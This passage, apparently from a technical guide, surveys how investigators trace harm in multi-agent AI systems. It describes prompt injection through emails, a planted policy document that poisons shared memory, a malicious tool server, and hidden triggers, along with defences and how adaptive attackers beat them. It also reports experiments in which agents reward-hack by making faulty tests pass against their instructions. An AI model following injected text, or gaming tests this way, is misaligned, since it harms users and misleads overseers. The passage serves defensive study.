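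A grant can also set different rules for different parts of an action. Louck and colleagues describe a system, PACT, that lets a web page supply the body of an email but never the recipient. Helen could let the scheduling agent choose the date and the number of guests but require the payee to come from the firm's list of suppliers. Most relayed requests would then go through without interrupting her, and a planted instruction could still cause the agent to book the wrong day but not to send money to a stranger.

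This stops working when the user wants the agent to find somebody new. Louck and colleagues give the example of a user who tells an agent to "add one dependency", meaning a software package the project will rely on. The user hasn't named one, so the agent can't do the task under a rule that accepts only names from the user. Accepting names from the catalogue would also let in the attacker's. Helen has the same problem the first time she asks for a hall in a city where the firm has no suppliers. Her agents can search and compare without asking her, but she should confirm the new payee before the first payment.

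## Tracing harm back through logs and message networks

Suppose Helen's purchasing agent skips that confirmation and sends £4,000 to a fraudster. The log shows that the scheduling agent read a stranger's email, then told the purchasing agent "Helen has approved the deposit", and that the purchasing agent paid. Three steps are easy to follow, but real logs can have more than a hundred, so researchers have tried asking a language model to read them and identify which agent went wrong.

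### The decisive step

To test this, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, built Who&When, a dataset of 184 annotated failures from 127 systems in which several agents work together on a question. The agents failed to find the answer without anyone attacking the systems.

The dataset defines a step as a decisive error if correcting it, and letting the later steps follow from the correction, would have turned the failure into a success. Let τ be the run, let Z be 1 for a failed run and 0 for a successful one, and let τ(i,t) be the run after somebody corrects what agent i did at step t. Then

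(i, t) is decisive if Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ(i,t)) = 0

If several steps qualify, the earliest one counts. Two steps qualify in Helen's log, because the scheduling agent could have reported the email as a stranger's request, and the purchasing agent could have asked Helen. The scheduling agent's step came first, so it counts, and it is a sensible place to start repairs. But the scheduling agent was infected, and the source was the stranger. This definition can't be used to identify the stranger, who never takes a turn in the log.

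Three experts spent about 84 hours labelling the failures in Who&When. They judged from the logs what a correction would have changed, and each was unsure about 15% to 30% of their own labels before they discussed them. The labels used as correct answers are therefore expert opinions that were not tested by rerunning the tasks.

Zhang and colleagues then had GPT-4o use three methods to look for the decisive step. The figures below are averages over two kinds of system, with and without the correct answer to the original question.

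| Method | What the model does | Right agent (%) | Right step (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | – | 20.6 | 11.6 |
| All at once | Reads the whole log, then names an agent and a step | 53.5 | 8.7 |
| Step by step | Reads one step at a time and stops at the first mistake it sees | 32.1 | 14.2 |
| Binary search | Decides which half of the log contains the mistake, then repeats with that half | 40.5 | 13.6 |

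The paper's headline accuracy figures, 53.5% for identifying the right agent and 14.2% for identifying the right step, come from two different methods. The method that reads the whole log at once found the right agent about half the time but did worse than guessing at finding the right step. On logs of 93 to 130 steps, all three methods had close to zero accuracy at finding the right step.

The methods did better at easier questions. On logs from Magentic-One, a carefully hand-built system, the method that reads the whole log at once chose a step within five of the correct one 43% of the time. Each method also correctly identified the agent that caused the most failures in that system overall. This could help a developer decide which agent to improve, but it isn't enough for investigating a single incident.

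GPT-4o is long superseded, so these percentages probably understate what a current model could do. Nian, Cao and colleagues (2026) mention other methods in *When Only the Final Text Survives*. FAMAS uses spectrum analysis, a way of locating faults in software, while other systems use causal analysis or models trained to trace faults. They point out that methods such as FAMAS need the complete log.

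### A planted policy

The source of harm can be missing from the list of suspects even when the log is complete. Ahad, Hossain and colleagues (May 2026) studied a pipeline of three agents that produces company reports. One retrieves the company's policies, one summarises them, and one writes the report. The agents share a document database, and their output goes back into it after each session. An attacker with permission to upload files adds one document that reads like a compliance policy and leads the agents to include customer or patient identifiers that the real rules forbid.

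The researchers tested 70 such documents, and 65 of them caused violations while passing every check by two safety classifiers, one of which was trained to spot poisoned memory. The abstract says that four classifiers detected nothing, but in the paper's own results the other two flagged 20% and 30% of the finished reports. In a longer test, the paper's measure of safety fell to 19% of its starting value within five sessions and was still at that level after 20.

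A company that finds identifiers in its board reports may decide that the model is faulty and retrain it. The document stays in the database, so the violations come back. Ahad and colleagues call this the Misattribution Gap, and their abstract says that in all 64 documented failures the attribution system "confidently blamed the model". They had applied the three Who&When methods to 64 failures that a planted document had caused, with these results:

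| Method | Verdicts on 64 failures |
|---|---|
| All at once | 32 memory, 32 model |
| Binary search | 64 model |
| Step by step | 64 "memory ambiguous" |

The abstract's claim holds for one of the three methods. Half of the 192 verdicts blamed the model. Ahad and colleagues argue that a company given the verdict "memory ambiguous" would retrain the model anyway, but an investigator could equally take that verdict as a reason to check the memory.

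As Zhang and colleagues designed them, all three methods return an agent and a step, so none could have identified the memory store, which is a database and not an agent. Ahad and colleagues must have changed the possible answers, but they do not explain how. They also call binary search "log-counterfactual", although the original method only reads the log, without testing what would have happened otherwise.

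The paper reports a p-value of 5 × 10⁻²² for the difference between binary search's score of zero and the 53.5% accuracy on Who&When. This comparison means little because the 53.5% measures how often a model picks the right agent from a team, while the new task was to choose between memory and model. Random guessing would get half of those choices right, and reading all at once also scored half.

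The original methods would probably have named the first agent to act on the policy. That agent is not the source, but naming it would have helped, because the obvious next step is to check what it had been reading.

### What an audit of the model can miss

Ahad and colleagues also offer a proof that the mistake is unavoidable. They argue that for any log from a system with poisoned memory, a system with clean memory and a misaligned model could have produced the same log, so no audit of the model can tell the two apart. They construct the second system by replacing the planted policy with harmless filler and training the model to leak identifiers at the same rate.

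The two logs differ, though. Under the proof's definition, a log includes the documents each agent retrieved, so one contains the policy and the other contains filler. The proof treats them as the same because the safety classifiers pass both, but an auditor who opened the documents would see the difference.

The auditor may not even need to open the documents. If the shared database were emptied, the misaligned model would keep leaking identifiers and the sound one would mostly stop. Ahad and colleagues make nearly this comparison when they run the agents with and without each planted document to measure its effect. Their theorem therefore covers only an auditor who sees what the agents produce but cannot inspect or change what they read, and Lieutenant 1 was in much the same position.

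In 59 of the 65 cases, the main test model, gpt-oss-20b, cited the planted document in its written reasoning as its authority for including the identifier. The classifiers checked only the finished report, not this reasoning.

The practical warning still holds, because a team that responds to every violation by retraining will leave the document where it is.

### Finding the document, and labelling it

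The paper's first remedy, Counterfactual Composition Testing, searches for the responsible document after the harm has occurred. It runs the agents three times to confirm that the violation recurs, then removes one document at a time, starting with those the agents retrieve most often, and runs the agents three more times after each removal. The culprit is the first document whose removal stops the violation. With 90 ordinary documents and one planted one, this takes at most 276 runs of the whole pipeline.

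The method identified the planted document in 21 of the 24 scenarios where the violation recurred. A rival tool that judges documents by their content found none. In the three misses, gpt-oss-20b kept including patient identifiers after the document was gone, apparently because the identifiers were already in the accumulated reports.

The method raised no false alarms in 14 harmless scenarios, but it stops at once if the first runs show no violation, so these scenarios mostly test that first step. They provide little evidence about whether it would blame the wrong document when the harm had another cause. Zero out of 14 is also compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to about 19%. The published figures come from the sixth attempt at the experiment, after the researchers had replaced one troublesome test document. The choice of attempt did not change the results much, since earlier attempts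 found 76% to 84% of the planted documents, counting all 25 scenarios, with at most one false alarm.

The second remedy records the origin of content from the start. FIDES, which labels content while an agent works, kept its labels only for the length of a session. Ahad and colleagues tested 110 pairings of a document with a model and report that the label was missing after the session ended in all of them, and that the attack succeeded in 101. Their replacement, Memory-Persistent Information-Flow Control, stores the label "external" in the database beside any uploaded document. When an agent retrieves that document, a filter removes instructions to include particular fields. This blocked 107 of the 110 attacks.

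A separate breakdown of 55 trials shows weaker results. The label survived in every trial, and the filter stopped all 24 attacks on financial reports. On health records, the filter stopped all seven attacks with Llama-3.1-8B and six of eight with OLMo-2-7B, but only one of eight with Mistral-7B and none of eight with gpt-oss-20b. Ahad and colleagues think the surrounding medical vocabulary led those last two models to treat identifiers as belonging in the report. They also acknowledge that an attacker could reword the instruction to get past the filter, and that an agent's summary of the document would enter the database as the company's own text. Louck's memory monitor was designed to address the second problem by keeping the outside label on any note based on outside content.

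Ahad and colleagues also tried looking for documents that turn up in response to very different queries, since a planted policy must do so to reach all three agents. This perfectly separated 18 planted documents from eight harmless ones. But a genuine company-wide policy might turn up just as widely, and an attacker could split the instruction among several narrower documents.

### Guessing the origin from the pattern of spread

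When agents belong to different companies, there may be no shared log, and an investigator may know only which agents have repeated a harmful message and which agents talk to each other. Shah and Zaman (2009), in *Rumors in a Network*, worked out how much this information reveals about where a rumour began.

In their model, one member of the network starts the rumour, everyone who hears it keeps it, and it crosses each link after a random delay. The delays all follow the same distribution. Suppose also that the network has no loops and that everyone has the same number of neighbours. Every order in which the rumour could have reached the infected members is then equally likely. The best guess at the source is the member from whom the rumour could have spread in the largest number of orders. Shah and Zaman call that number rumour centrality:

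R(v) = N! ÷ (product of T(u) over all infected members u)

N is the number of infected members. If v started the rumour, T(u) is the number of infected members who received it through u, counting u itself.

In a network of five infected agents, A is linked to B and C, and B is also linked to D and E. If the message started at A, it reached five agents through A, three through B (B, D and E), and one each through C, D and E. That gives R(A) = 120 ÷ (5 × 3) = 8.

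| Suspected source | T for A, B, C, D, E | R | Chance of being the source |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5, 3, 1, 1, 1 | 8 | 29% |
| B | 2, 5, 1, 1, 1 | 12 | 43% |
| C | 4, 3, 5, 1, 1 | 2 | 7% |
| D | 2, 4, 1, 5, 1 | 3 | 11% |
| E | 2, 4, 1, 1, 5 | 3 | 11% |

The last column divides each score by the total of 28, which assumes that all five agents were equally suspect beforehand. B is the best guess, but its probability is below one half.

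On a network without loops, the agent with the highest score also has the smallest total distance to the others, so the method in effect looks for the middle of the outbreak. *Contagion Source Detection in Epidemic and Infodemic Outbreaks* (2023), an overview of the field, describes this equivalence and fast ways to find that agent.

Waiting for the rumour to spread further doesn't necessarily help. If the members form a line, the chance of finding the source falls towards zero as the rumour spreads. If everyone has three neighbours, the chance settles at one in four. Shah and Zaman proved that for any larger fixed number of neighbours, it can't exceed one in two in the long run. In some irregular networks that grow more slowly, the chance approaches certainty. For networks with loops, Shah and Zaman use an approximation. In simulations, it found the source or came within a few links of it.

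The calculation requires a complete list of infected agents and a single starting point. An attacker who runs three accounts, as in Microsoft's fake audit, would create more than one starting point. The calculation can also identify only agents in the mapped network, so if an outsider sent the first message, it can at best find the first victim. A platform with reliable arrival times can usually find that victim by sorting the messages, so the method is mainly useful when those times are missing or unreliable.

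### Telling attackers from infected agents

An investigator who can read the messages has more evidence than one who has only the network map. *INFA-GUARD* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, January 2026) describes a guard that monitors a group of agents as they discuss a problem and is designed to separate attackers from the agents they have persuaded. Earlier guards generally sorted agents into good and bad.

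INFA-Guard defines an infected agent as one that the attacker does not directly control and that resisted the attack at the start but had given in by round k. To show why such agents matter, Zhou and colleagues let attackers act for one round, then compared a defence that dealt only with the attackers with one that also dealt with infected agents. By the third round, attack success under the first defence was 11% higher for attacks on memory and 30% higher for attacks through tools than under the second.

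Whether an agent counts as infected depends on its own conclusion. An agent that forwards a false claim word for word but gives the right answer itself doesn't count, so the definition misses faithful conduits. "Attacker" also includes agents whose memory or tools somebody else has corrupted. In the terms used here, some of those agents are the first victims.

The guard turns each agent's messages into embeddings and takes the latest embedding, the change since the previous round and the average so far. A neural network combines these with the same information about the agent's neighbours. Two separate output heads then give the probability that the agent is an attacker and the probability that it is infected.

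Training also penalises the network for finding an infected agent with no suspicious neighbours. For each agent, the penalty is

P(infected) × (1 − highest P(attacker) among neighbours)² × (1 − highest P(infected) among neighbours)²

Suppose the guard gives an agent an 80% chance of being infected, and its neighbours score at most 10% as attackers and 20% as infected. The penalty is 0.8 × 0.9² × 0.8² ≈ 0.41. If one neighbour instead scores 90% as an attacker, the penalty falls to 0.8 × 0.1² × 0.8² ≈ 0.005. While the guard is running, a related rule re-examines any agent that looks infected but isolated, and either clears it or marks a neighbour as an attacker or as infected.

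INFA-Guard replaces a suspected attacker with a copy of the agent it considers least likely to be an attacker, including that agent's model, role, memory and tools. It keeps an infected agent but has a language model remove the harmful content from the agent's reply. Because replacement also changes the memory, it can work even when the suspected attacker was really a victim.

Zhou and colleagues measured the share of agents that gave a malicious or wrong response after three rounds. These are their results with GPT-4o-mini, alongside G-Safeguard, an earlier guard that does not look for infected agents separately:

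| Attack | No defence (%) | G-Safeguard (%) | INFA-Guard (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Through tools | 67.5 | 13.1 | 2.1 |
| On memory | 38.3 | 18.0 | 6.1 |
| Prompt injection, common-sense questions | 59.3 | 31.7 | 23.3 |
| Prompt injection, general knowledge | 41.0 | 17.5 | 15.0 |
| Prompt injection, school mathematics | 18.0 | 6.7 | 6.7 |

INFA-Guard improves on G-Safeguard by a large margin against tool and memory attacks, but by little or nothing on two of the three prompt-injection tests. With a Qwen model, AgentSafe had a lower rate against tool attacks than INFA-Guard (0.3% compared with 3.7%), although Zhou and colleagues say INFA-Guard had the lowest rate in every scenario. Without retraining, INFA-Guard also reduced the rate from 20.9% to 9.1% in groups of 20 agents and from 17.3% to 9.2% in groups of 50.

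These figures show that attacks spread less, but not that the guard named the right agents, because replacing an infected agent by mistake also stops it from spreading anything. The guard needs labelled examples for training and at least one round of conversation before it can act.

Investigators should be most careful with the neighbour rule. Zhou and colleagues prove that a chain of infected agents connects every infected agent to an attacker, but the proof assumes that infection can only come from another agent. In the pipeline with the planted policy, the infection came from a document in a database. Each of the three agents would have infected neighbours, so their infections would fit the rule even though none of them was an attacker. INFA-Guard might clean the agents' replies in every session while the document stayed in the database. In the GitHub demonstration, Claude had no neighbouring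 agents.

### When a recipient becomes a source

Agents can also start misbehaving without a bad neighbour or planted text. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments in November 2026 with about 20,000 agents. Each agent had to solve a programming problem with one faulty test that correct code would always fail. The instructions forbade writing code just to satisfy a test and told agents to report any task they couldn't complete as specified. An agent cheated if it made the faulty test pass.

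Most of the experiments used one model, gpt-5.6-luna. When its agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, 33% cheated in the first round, before they had any teammate's work to copy. Vaid traced this to one sentence in the team's instructions, which said that code passing the visible tests is accepted. A guard that always traces cheating to a neighbouring agent would have either missed these cheaters or blamed another agent for their behaviour.

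Agents cheated far more often after seeing examples of cheating. When a team's shared record showed a cheat marked "accepted", 94% of the agents that saw it cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Marking cheats as rejected reduced this only partly. When an AI reviewer had rejected nearly every cheat, 59 of the 172 agents that saw one in the record still cheated. Claude Opus 5.5 never did so, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

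In the first experiment, every agent that cheated wrote its own code. A search for copied text would therefore find little to connect the cheats, and each agent was the source of its own. The example still mattered, and the experiments allow an estimate of how much. Suppose that a share p₁ of agents cheat after seeing an example and a share p₀ cheat without one, and that seeing an example never puts an agent off. The proportion of cheaters who would otherwise have stayed honest is then

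(p₁ − p₀) ÷ p₁

| Situation | With an example (%) | Without (%) | Cheaters who would otherwise have been honest (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One accepted cheat in the record, gpt-5.6-luna | 96 | 44 | 54 |
| The same, gpt-4.1 | 86 | 9 | 90 |
| The same, gpt-5.6-terra | 58 | 17 | 71 |
| New problem in the same conversation, gpt-5.6-luna | 70 | 32 | 54 |
| New problem, fresh agent with the first agent's notes, gpt-5.6-luna | 39 | 32 | 18 |

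The first three rows are a fairer comparison than the 94% and 4% because they come from records that Vaid prepared. In the 94% and 4% comparison, teams with an honest record may have been working on problems that tempted nobody to cheat. If gpt-5.6-luna cheated and the log contained an accepted example, an investigator could say only that about half of such cheats would not have happened without the example. For gpt-4.1, the same log would support a much stronger conclusion.

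The last two rows show how far cheating carried over to a second problem. That problem came with an empty record, so nothing there suggested cheating, but earlier exposure still more than doubled the cheating rate within the same conversation. Most of the effect disappeared when a fresh agent took over with only written notes. In another experiment, with networks of 256 agents, cheating spread on the first problem, but none of 3,055 agents cheated on the second. The carry-over seems to depend on the agent keeping its earlier conversation, which suggests that restarting an exposed agent may provide much of the benefit of replacing it.

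In those networks, each agent saw the work of six neighbours, and Vaid planted one cheater. On the first problem, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. This gap is weaker evidence for judging agents by their neighbours than it looks, because a problem that tempts one agent to cheat probably tempts the agents around it too. Some agents also cheated before any neighbour had. Another experiment may explain why. When agents saw six honest teammates fail the faulty test, 14% cheated, although they had no cheat to copy.

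Warnings helped if they came early enough. When an honest agent named the faulty test and the rule in the team's chat, cheating fell to 20% if the record did not mark the cheat as accepted, but 82% still cheated if it did. An investigator should therefore look for when the system accepted the first cheat, as well as which agent wrote it.

### When only the final text survives

When people paste agents' output into emails and reports, they leave out the log. Nian and colleagues propose putting the tracing evidence in the text itself. Their method, Implicit Execution Tracing, first published in March 2026, gives each agent a secret key that slightly shifts the probabilities from which its model picks each token. The shift is too small for readers to notice, and in the researchers' tests it did not significantly affect how well the agents solved arithmetic and school mathematics problems.

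An auditor with a register of the keys can later work out who wrote what. The auditor scores how well each token fits each agent's key, then averages the scores over a sliding window because a single token provides little evidence. A sustained change in the gap between the two highest averages marks a boundary between authors. The auditor then assigns each stretch of text to the agent whose key fits it best.

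In conversations among four to six agents, this method assigned 82% to 87% of tokens to the correct agent. Language models guessing who wrote each token from the text alone got at most 32% right. Two existing watermarking methods, adapted to give each agent its own key, reached 74% to 84%, so most of the improvement over guessing comes from using any keyed signal.

Nian and colleagues also removed the agents' names from Who&When logs and tested three methods of finding the agent responsible for each failure. The methods were right at most 4.2% of the time without the signal, and 21.5% to 24.5% of the time with names recovered from it. The higher scores are still below chance, although Nian and colleagues call them "usable attribution". Their scores for intact logs match those that Zhang and colleagues reported for automatically generated systems, where picking an agent at random was right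 29.1% of the time. An auditor with the register has the list of agents, and so could pick one at random without reading the logs.

The signal is better evidence of who wrote a passage than of who caused a failure. Because the score depends only on the tokens, a faithful conduit that copies a passage exactly should leave the author's signal in place, while an agent that rewrites the passage replaces that signal with its own. Charlie's questionnaire would have carried Charlie's signal and none of Alice's. Nian and colleagues say that heavy rewriting wears the signal away, and they assume that every agent cooperates. They do not try to handle forgery, although an agent might be able to implicate another just by pasting in its old text.

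An outside attacker has no key in the register. The method assigns every stretch of text to the registered agent that fits it best, so it would attribute a hostile passage copied from a web page to an agent that did not write it, unless the auditor set a minimum score and left weak matches unassigned.

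## Testing a suspected component by changing its input

The log shows that the scheduling agent read a stranger's email and then reported that Helen had approved the deposit. It doesn't show whether the agent would have sent that report without the email. An investigator can find out by rerunning the agent with the email changed, and by giving the original email to a different agent.

### Two components and two inputs

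The scheduling agent is the suspect component and the email is the suspect input. The reference component is another agent that does the same job, which the investigator has separate reasons to trust. To make the clean input, the investigator replaces the payment request in the email with harmless text of about the same length. Deleting the email would be a worse comparison, since the agent might behave differently just because it had nothing to answer.

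A language model's output varies, so the investigator runs each combination 20 times and counts the runs in which the agent reports an approval that Helen never gave. Here are three invented results:

| Suspect agent, suspect email | Suspect agent, clean email | Reference agent, suspect email | Reference agent, clean email | What it points to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 0 | 17 | 0 | The agent is a conduit |
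| 18 | 17 | 0 | 0 | The agent is a source |
| 18 | 0 | 0 | 0 | The agent is unusually gullible, or waits for a trigger |

With results of 18, 0, 17 and 0, the false approval depends on the email, not on which agent reads it. The scheduling agent is infected, and whoever wrote the email is the source.

With results of 18, 17, 0 and 0, the false approval depends on which agent is used. The postmark-mcp package would have given a more extreme result, because it copied every email regardless of the text, while Postmark's own code did not. The investigator still has to find out which part of the agent is responsible. Somebody may have planted a note in its memory, so the next step is to repeat the test with parts of the memory removed, as Counterfactual Composition Testing does with documents.

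If the counts are 18, 0, 0 and 0, the harm occurs only with both this agent and this email. The agent may be easier to fool than the reference, or somebody may have built it to misbehave when it sees a certain cue. The investigator can try more reference agents. If most of them also obey the email, the first reference was just unusually careful. The investigator can also reword the email. A gullible agent should fall for other versions of the request, while an agent with a trigger may ignore them. An agent with a trigger may also respond to the cue in a harmless message, but the investigator has to guess the cue to test this.

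Real tests often give mixed results. In Vaid's cheating experiments, seeing an accepted cheat made both gpt-4.1 and gpt-5.6-luna cheat more, but gpt-5.6-luna also cheated often without seeing one. Either model would have looked far more suspicious when compared with Claude Opus 5.5, which never copied an accepted cheat.

Changing the model also changes behaviour that has nothing to do with the harm. *The Replay Gap* (2026) reports tests that swapped one model for another early in a run. The next action differed in 73.9% of cases in one direction and 76.7% in the other, compared with 35.2% and 5.6% when the model stayed the same. Since any two runs may differ somewhere, an investigator should count how often the specific harm occurs.

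The two emails should also appear to come from the same sender through the same channel. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) describes an experiment that moved identical wrong claims between a model's own reasoning and messages from a user, a tool or memory. Changing only the apparent origin raised the rate at which the model openly corrected the claims by 23 to 93 percentage points.

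### How many runs to do

Twenty runs per combination are plenty to distinguish a count of 18 from 0, but not to reliably distinguish 18 from 12, since that difference could arise by chance from the same underlying rate. A count of 0 in 20 is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 14%.

For two rates p₁ and p₂, the approximate number of runs needed for each combination is

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

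This gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level.

| Rates to separate | Runs per combination |
|---|---|
| 90% and 50% | 17 |
| 50% and 30% | 91 |
| 90% and 80% | 197 |
| 10% and 5% | 432 |

Testing all four combinations would take more than 1,700 runs in the last case. These runs measure the agent's response to only one email. To learn how the agent handles hostile emails in general, the investigator needs to test many different emails and treat each email, not each run, as an independent case.

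### Sending known text through a relay

A component can distort messages without causing the harm under investigation. To check for distortion, the investigator sends the component a known text and compares the output with the original, both for wording and for meaning.

Zeng (2026), in *Faithful, Not Corrective*, tested chains of six relays this way. Each message contained 12 invented facts, such as who was responsible for a task and when it was due, and each relay had to pass on all of them in one of five formats. A program scored wording by looking for each fact's original phrasing. To score meaning, a strong model answered 12 questions about the relayed message, and a program checked its answers against the original facts.

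With a strong model as the relay, at least 97.3% of the meaning survived six hops in every format. In one format, the wording score was 8.3 points lower than the meaning score because the relay had rephrased facts without changing them. With a small model of 1.5 billion parameters, only 61% to 82% of the meaning survived, and in three formats the meaning score was three to five points below the wording score because the relay had kept the names and numbers but mixed up the relationships between them. Checking only the wording would have overstated the strong relay's errors and missed some of the weak relay's.

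Zeng also replaced a name with a wrong one after the third hop. The wrong name was still there at the end of 83% to 100% of chains, depending on the format. This test used only the small model, and nothing in the message could have revealed the correct name. Still, a relay that repeats a falsehood may be doing what its operator asked.

The test messages should include doubts and attributions, such as "the customer says a manager approved this", because a relay can drop these while keeping every name and number. *From 'May' to 'Is'* (2026) measured how rewriting changes the certainty of a statement. For one Claude 4.5 model working on medical text, distortion rose from 20% after one rewrite to 40% after five.

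The relay should also keep its normal instructions during the test. *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (2025) found that restrictive prompts reduce distortion, and *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025) warns that telling agents to be as accurate as possible may inflate the results. Zeng's relays were told to pass on the complete message, so his figures may overstate how faithful relays are without that instruction.

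### Rerunning an agent before it acts

Three defences run a similar experiment while an agent is working. They all change the input but never use a reference component, so they can detect a hostile email but not a tool like postmark-mcp, whose own code is harmful.

*MELON* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) runs the agent a second time with the same tool results but replaces the user's request with a neutral one, such as to summarise the content and carry out any instructions in it. If the agent proposes the same payment in both runs, the payment probably came from the tool results, and MELON stops the agent. MELON also stores earlier tool calls from the second run, because an agent without the user's task may reach the attacker's task sooner.

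On AgentDojo with GPT-4o, MELON reduced attack success from 16.1% to 0.24%, but it also reduced the share of harmless tasks completed from 80.4% to 68.0% and roughly doubled the cost of model calls. It wrongly stopped nine of the 97 harmless tasks. All nine told the agent to follow instructions from an outside source, such as a to-do list on a website. Zhu and colleagues count these as real security risks, even though the user had asked the agent to follow those instructions. Of 66 attacks that got past MELON, 73% worked through the agent's messages to the user, which MELON doesn't compare.

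The paper's full title calls the defence "provable". The proof covers a version that does many reruns with different neutral requests and combines the results by vote, and it shows that errors become exponentially rarer as reruns are added. It assumes that the reruns make independent errors, which is doubtful when the same model reads the same hostile text each time.

Kim, Parmar and colleagues (2026), in *CausalArmor*, save time by testing only consequential actions, such as sending or writing something. A smaller model calculates how probable the proposed action is, then repeats the calculation with one part of the context removed at a time. The influence of a part X on an action Y is

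influence(X) = [log P(Y with everything) − log P(Y without X)] ÷ length of Y in tokens

Suppose a payment instruction is 20 tokens long and has a log-probability of −10. Removing the user's request lowers this to −12, and removing the email instead lowers it to −50. Dividing each drop by the instruction's length gives the request an influence of 2 ÷ 20 = 0.1 and the email an influence of 40 ÷ 20 = 2. By default, CausalArmor intervenes whenever an outside text has more influence than the user's request. It has another model remove instructions from that text, hides the reasoning the agent produced after reading it, and lets the agent choose again.

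Removing one part at a time can miss an instruction that appears in two documents, because removing either document changes little and both can score low. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could spread influence across several texts, but argue that this is hard to do in natural language.

*AttriGuard* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) keeps the user's request and weakens the outside text. A model rewrites the text so that it keeps its facts but no longer reads as a command. For example, "You should send the report" becomes a statement that the text says the report should be sent. The agent then chooses its next action again, with its earlier actions unchanged. If it makes the same tool call, the original call goes ahead. If it picks the same tool with different details, another model checks whether the call fits the user's request. AttriGuard blocks everything else.

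All three methods have results for Gemini 2.5 Flash, a model since superseded, on AgentDojo's standard attack. Kim and colleagues measured the first two rows, and He and colleagues the third:

| Method | Attack success without and with it (%) | Harmless tasks completed without and with it (%) | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| MELON | 32.5 → 0.5 | 53.6 → 49.5 | 2.2 times |
| CausalArmor | 32.5 → 0.6 | 53.6 → 56.3 | 1.3 times |
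| AttriGuard | 33.0 → 0 | 57.6 → 67.4 | 2.8 times |

AttriGuard's running time comes from tests under attack and the other two from harmless tasks, so the three aren't directly comparable. AttriGuard's evaluation also excluded 62 of 944 attack cases, in which the user had handed the decision to outside text or the attack needed no tool call. The apparent gains in completed tasks aren't reliable either, since CausalArmor reduced completion from 92.8% to 86.6% with Gemini 3 Pro, and AttriGuard reduced it from 59.8% to 54.4% with Llama 3.3.

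The methods differ much more when attackers adapt. He and colleagues simulated an attacker who knew the defence, saw its decisions and had 200 attempts at each of 61 cases. The attacker succeeded in 82% of cases against MELON and 6.6% against AttriGuard, which ran at a stricter setting than in the table. Every successful attack on AttriGuard persuaded the agent to visit a particular website, which could pass for a sensible step in the user's task.

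### When a legitimate tool looks like an attacker

Suppose a user asks an agent to pay Alice, and the agent looks up her account number. The agent makes the payment in all 20 runs with the lookup result and in none without it. A second agent behaves the same way. The two-by-two table then has the same pattern as for the hostile email, even though the lookup tool worked correctly.

Ahad, Hossain and colleagues (2026), in *Influence Is Not Authority*, tested how much this matters for the runtime defences. They built 24 cases in which the user authorised an action, kept the action the same, and varied only whether one necessary detail came from the user or from a legitimate tool. They scored each action with their own reconstruction of CausalArmor's influence measure because they could not get the original code for it.

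Getting the detail from the tool made the action look more like an attack in all 24 cases with both scoring models. The score moved by an average of 1.18 points with Llama and 1.01 with Gemma. Replacing the authorised action with an unauthorised one, such as paying Mallory, moved it by only another 0.53 and 0.46 points, so the measure responds to attacks but responds more strongly to ordinary tool use. A threshold that avoided every false alarm caught only 25% of the unauthorised actions with Llama and 37.5% with Gemma.

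This is a serious problem if the score is used to decide what to block. It is less serious for CausalArmor as a whole, which responds to an alarm by cleaning the text and letting the agent try again. The cleaning should leave Alice's account number in place, which may be why Kim and colleagues found only modest losses on harmless tasks.

In the same 24 cases, with ten runs of each, AttriGuard blocked 47.1% of authorised actions and 36.3% of unauthorised ones. Unauthorised actions more often matched the rerun exactly and so skipped the later review, though that review blocked them more often when they reached it. The data don't settle which kind AttriGuard blocks more often. The 480 runs are repeats of 24 cases, and the 95% interval that accounts for this extends from 36.3 points fewer unauthorised actions blocked to 14.6 points more. If the runs were independent, the difference would be fairly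 strong evidence that AttriGuard blocks authorised actions more often.

AttriGuard did better when agents ran tasks to the end. On 14 tasks with a conflicting instruction in the outside text, it reduced the number of runs with the unauthorised outcome from 17 of 70 to two. The agent went on to do what the user wanted in 12 of the 13 cases where AttriGuard blocked an unauthorised action, but in none of the nine where it blocked an authorised one.

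These tests can show that an email or a tool result led to a payment, but somebody still has to check whether the user allowed that payment. PACE's permission check does this using the user's request. An investigator can do it by comparing the payee and amount with what Helen had approved.

### What a rerun can miss

Some components misbehave only on rare inputs. If a trigger appears in one message in 1,000, an investigator needs about 3,000 realistic messages for a 95% chance of including it at least once. Rerunning the original email avoids this problem if the trigger was in the email. But a component may respond to the date, the user's account or the number of earlier calls, so the investigator should reproduce those too. For example, a tool that turns malicious only after several months would pass any test that set its clock back to the first week.

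A component may also behave differently because it is being tested. Placeholder names, a new account or an unusual burst of identical requests can give the test away. Mixing test messages into normal traffic makes this harder, as does using realistic content. The problem is worst with a remote tool server, whose operator can see who is calling and can replace the code before the investigator arrives. Catching such a server altering a message is strong evidence against it, but a clean result is weak evidence in its favour. (A marketplace that tests many components at once has the same difficulty.)

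The state that led to the harm may no longer exist. The scheduling agent's memory may have changed since it read the email, and the company hosting its model may have updated or withdrawn the model. Even with a saved copy, an investigator can restore the agent incorrectly without noticing. Pakhomov and Nijkamp restored saved copies of a simulated environment in which tools sometimes failed at random. In all 24 states tested, five restored copies agreed with one another. But they diverged from the original run in nine states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved copy had omitted the random-number generator's position, and restoring it removed every difference.

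That experiment used a fixed program in place of a language model, so it doesn't show how much such a gap would change an agent's decisions. It does show that reruns can agree with each other without matching the original run. Pakhomov and Nijkamp recommend first continuing from the saved state without changes and comparing the result with the original run.

An investigator looking into a past incident has only one live run to compare with the reruns. If the original email produces the false approval in 18 of 20 reruns, the restored agent is probably close enough to the original to test. If it does so in only one of 20, the incident may have been bad luck or the restored agent may be missing something. In that case, getting no false approvals with the clean email would be very weak evidence that the original email was to blame.

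## Dividing blame between author and relay

Suppose the reruns show Helen's investigator clearly how the £4,000 left the firm. A stranger wrote an email claiming that Helen had approved a deposit. A mail tool server fetched it unchanged. The scheduling agent summarised it as "Helen has approved the deposit", leaving out who had said so, and the purchasing agent paid without asking her.

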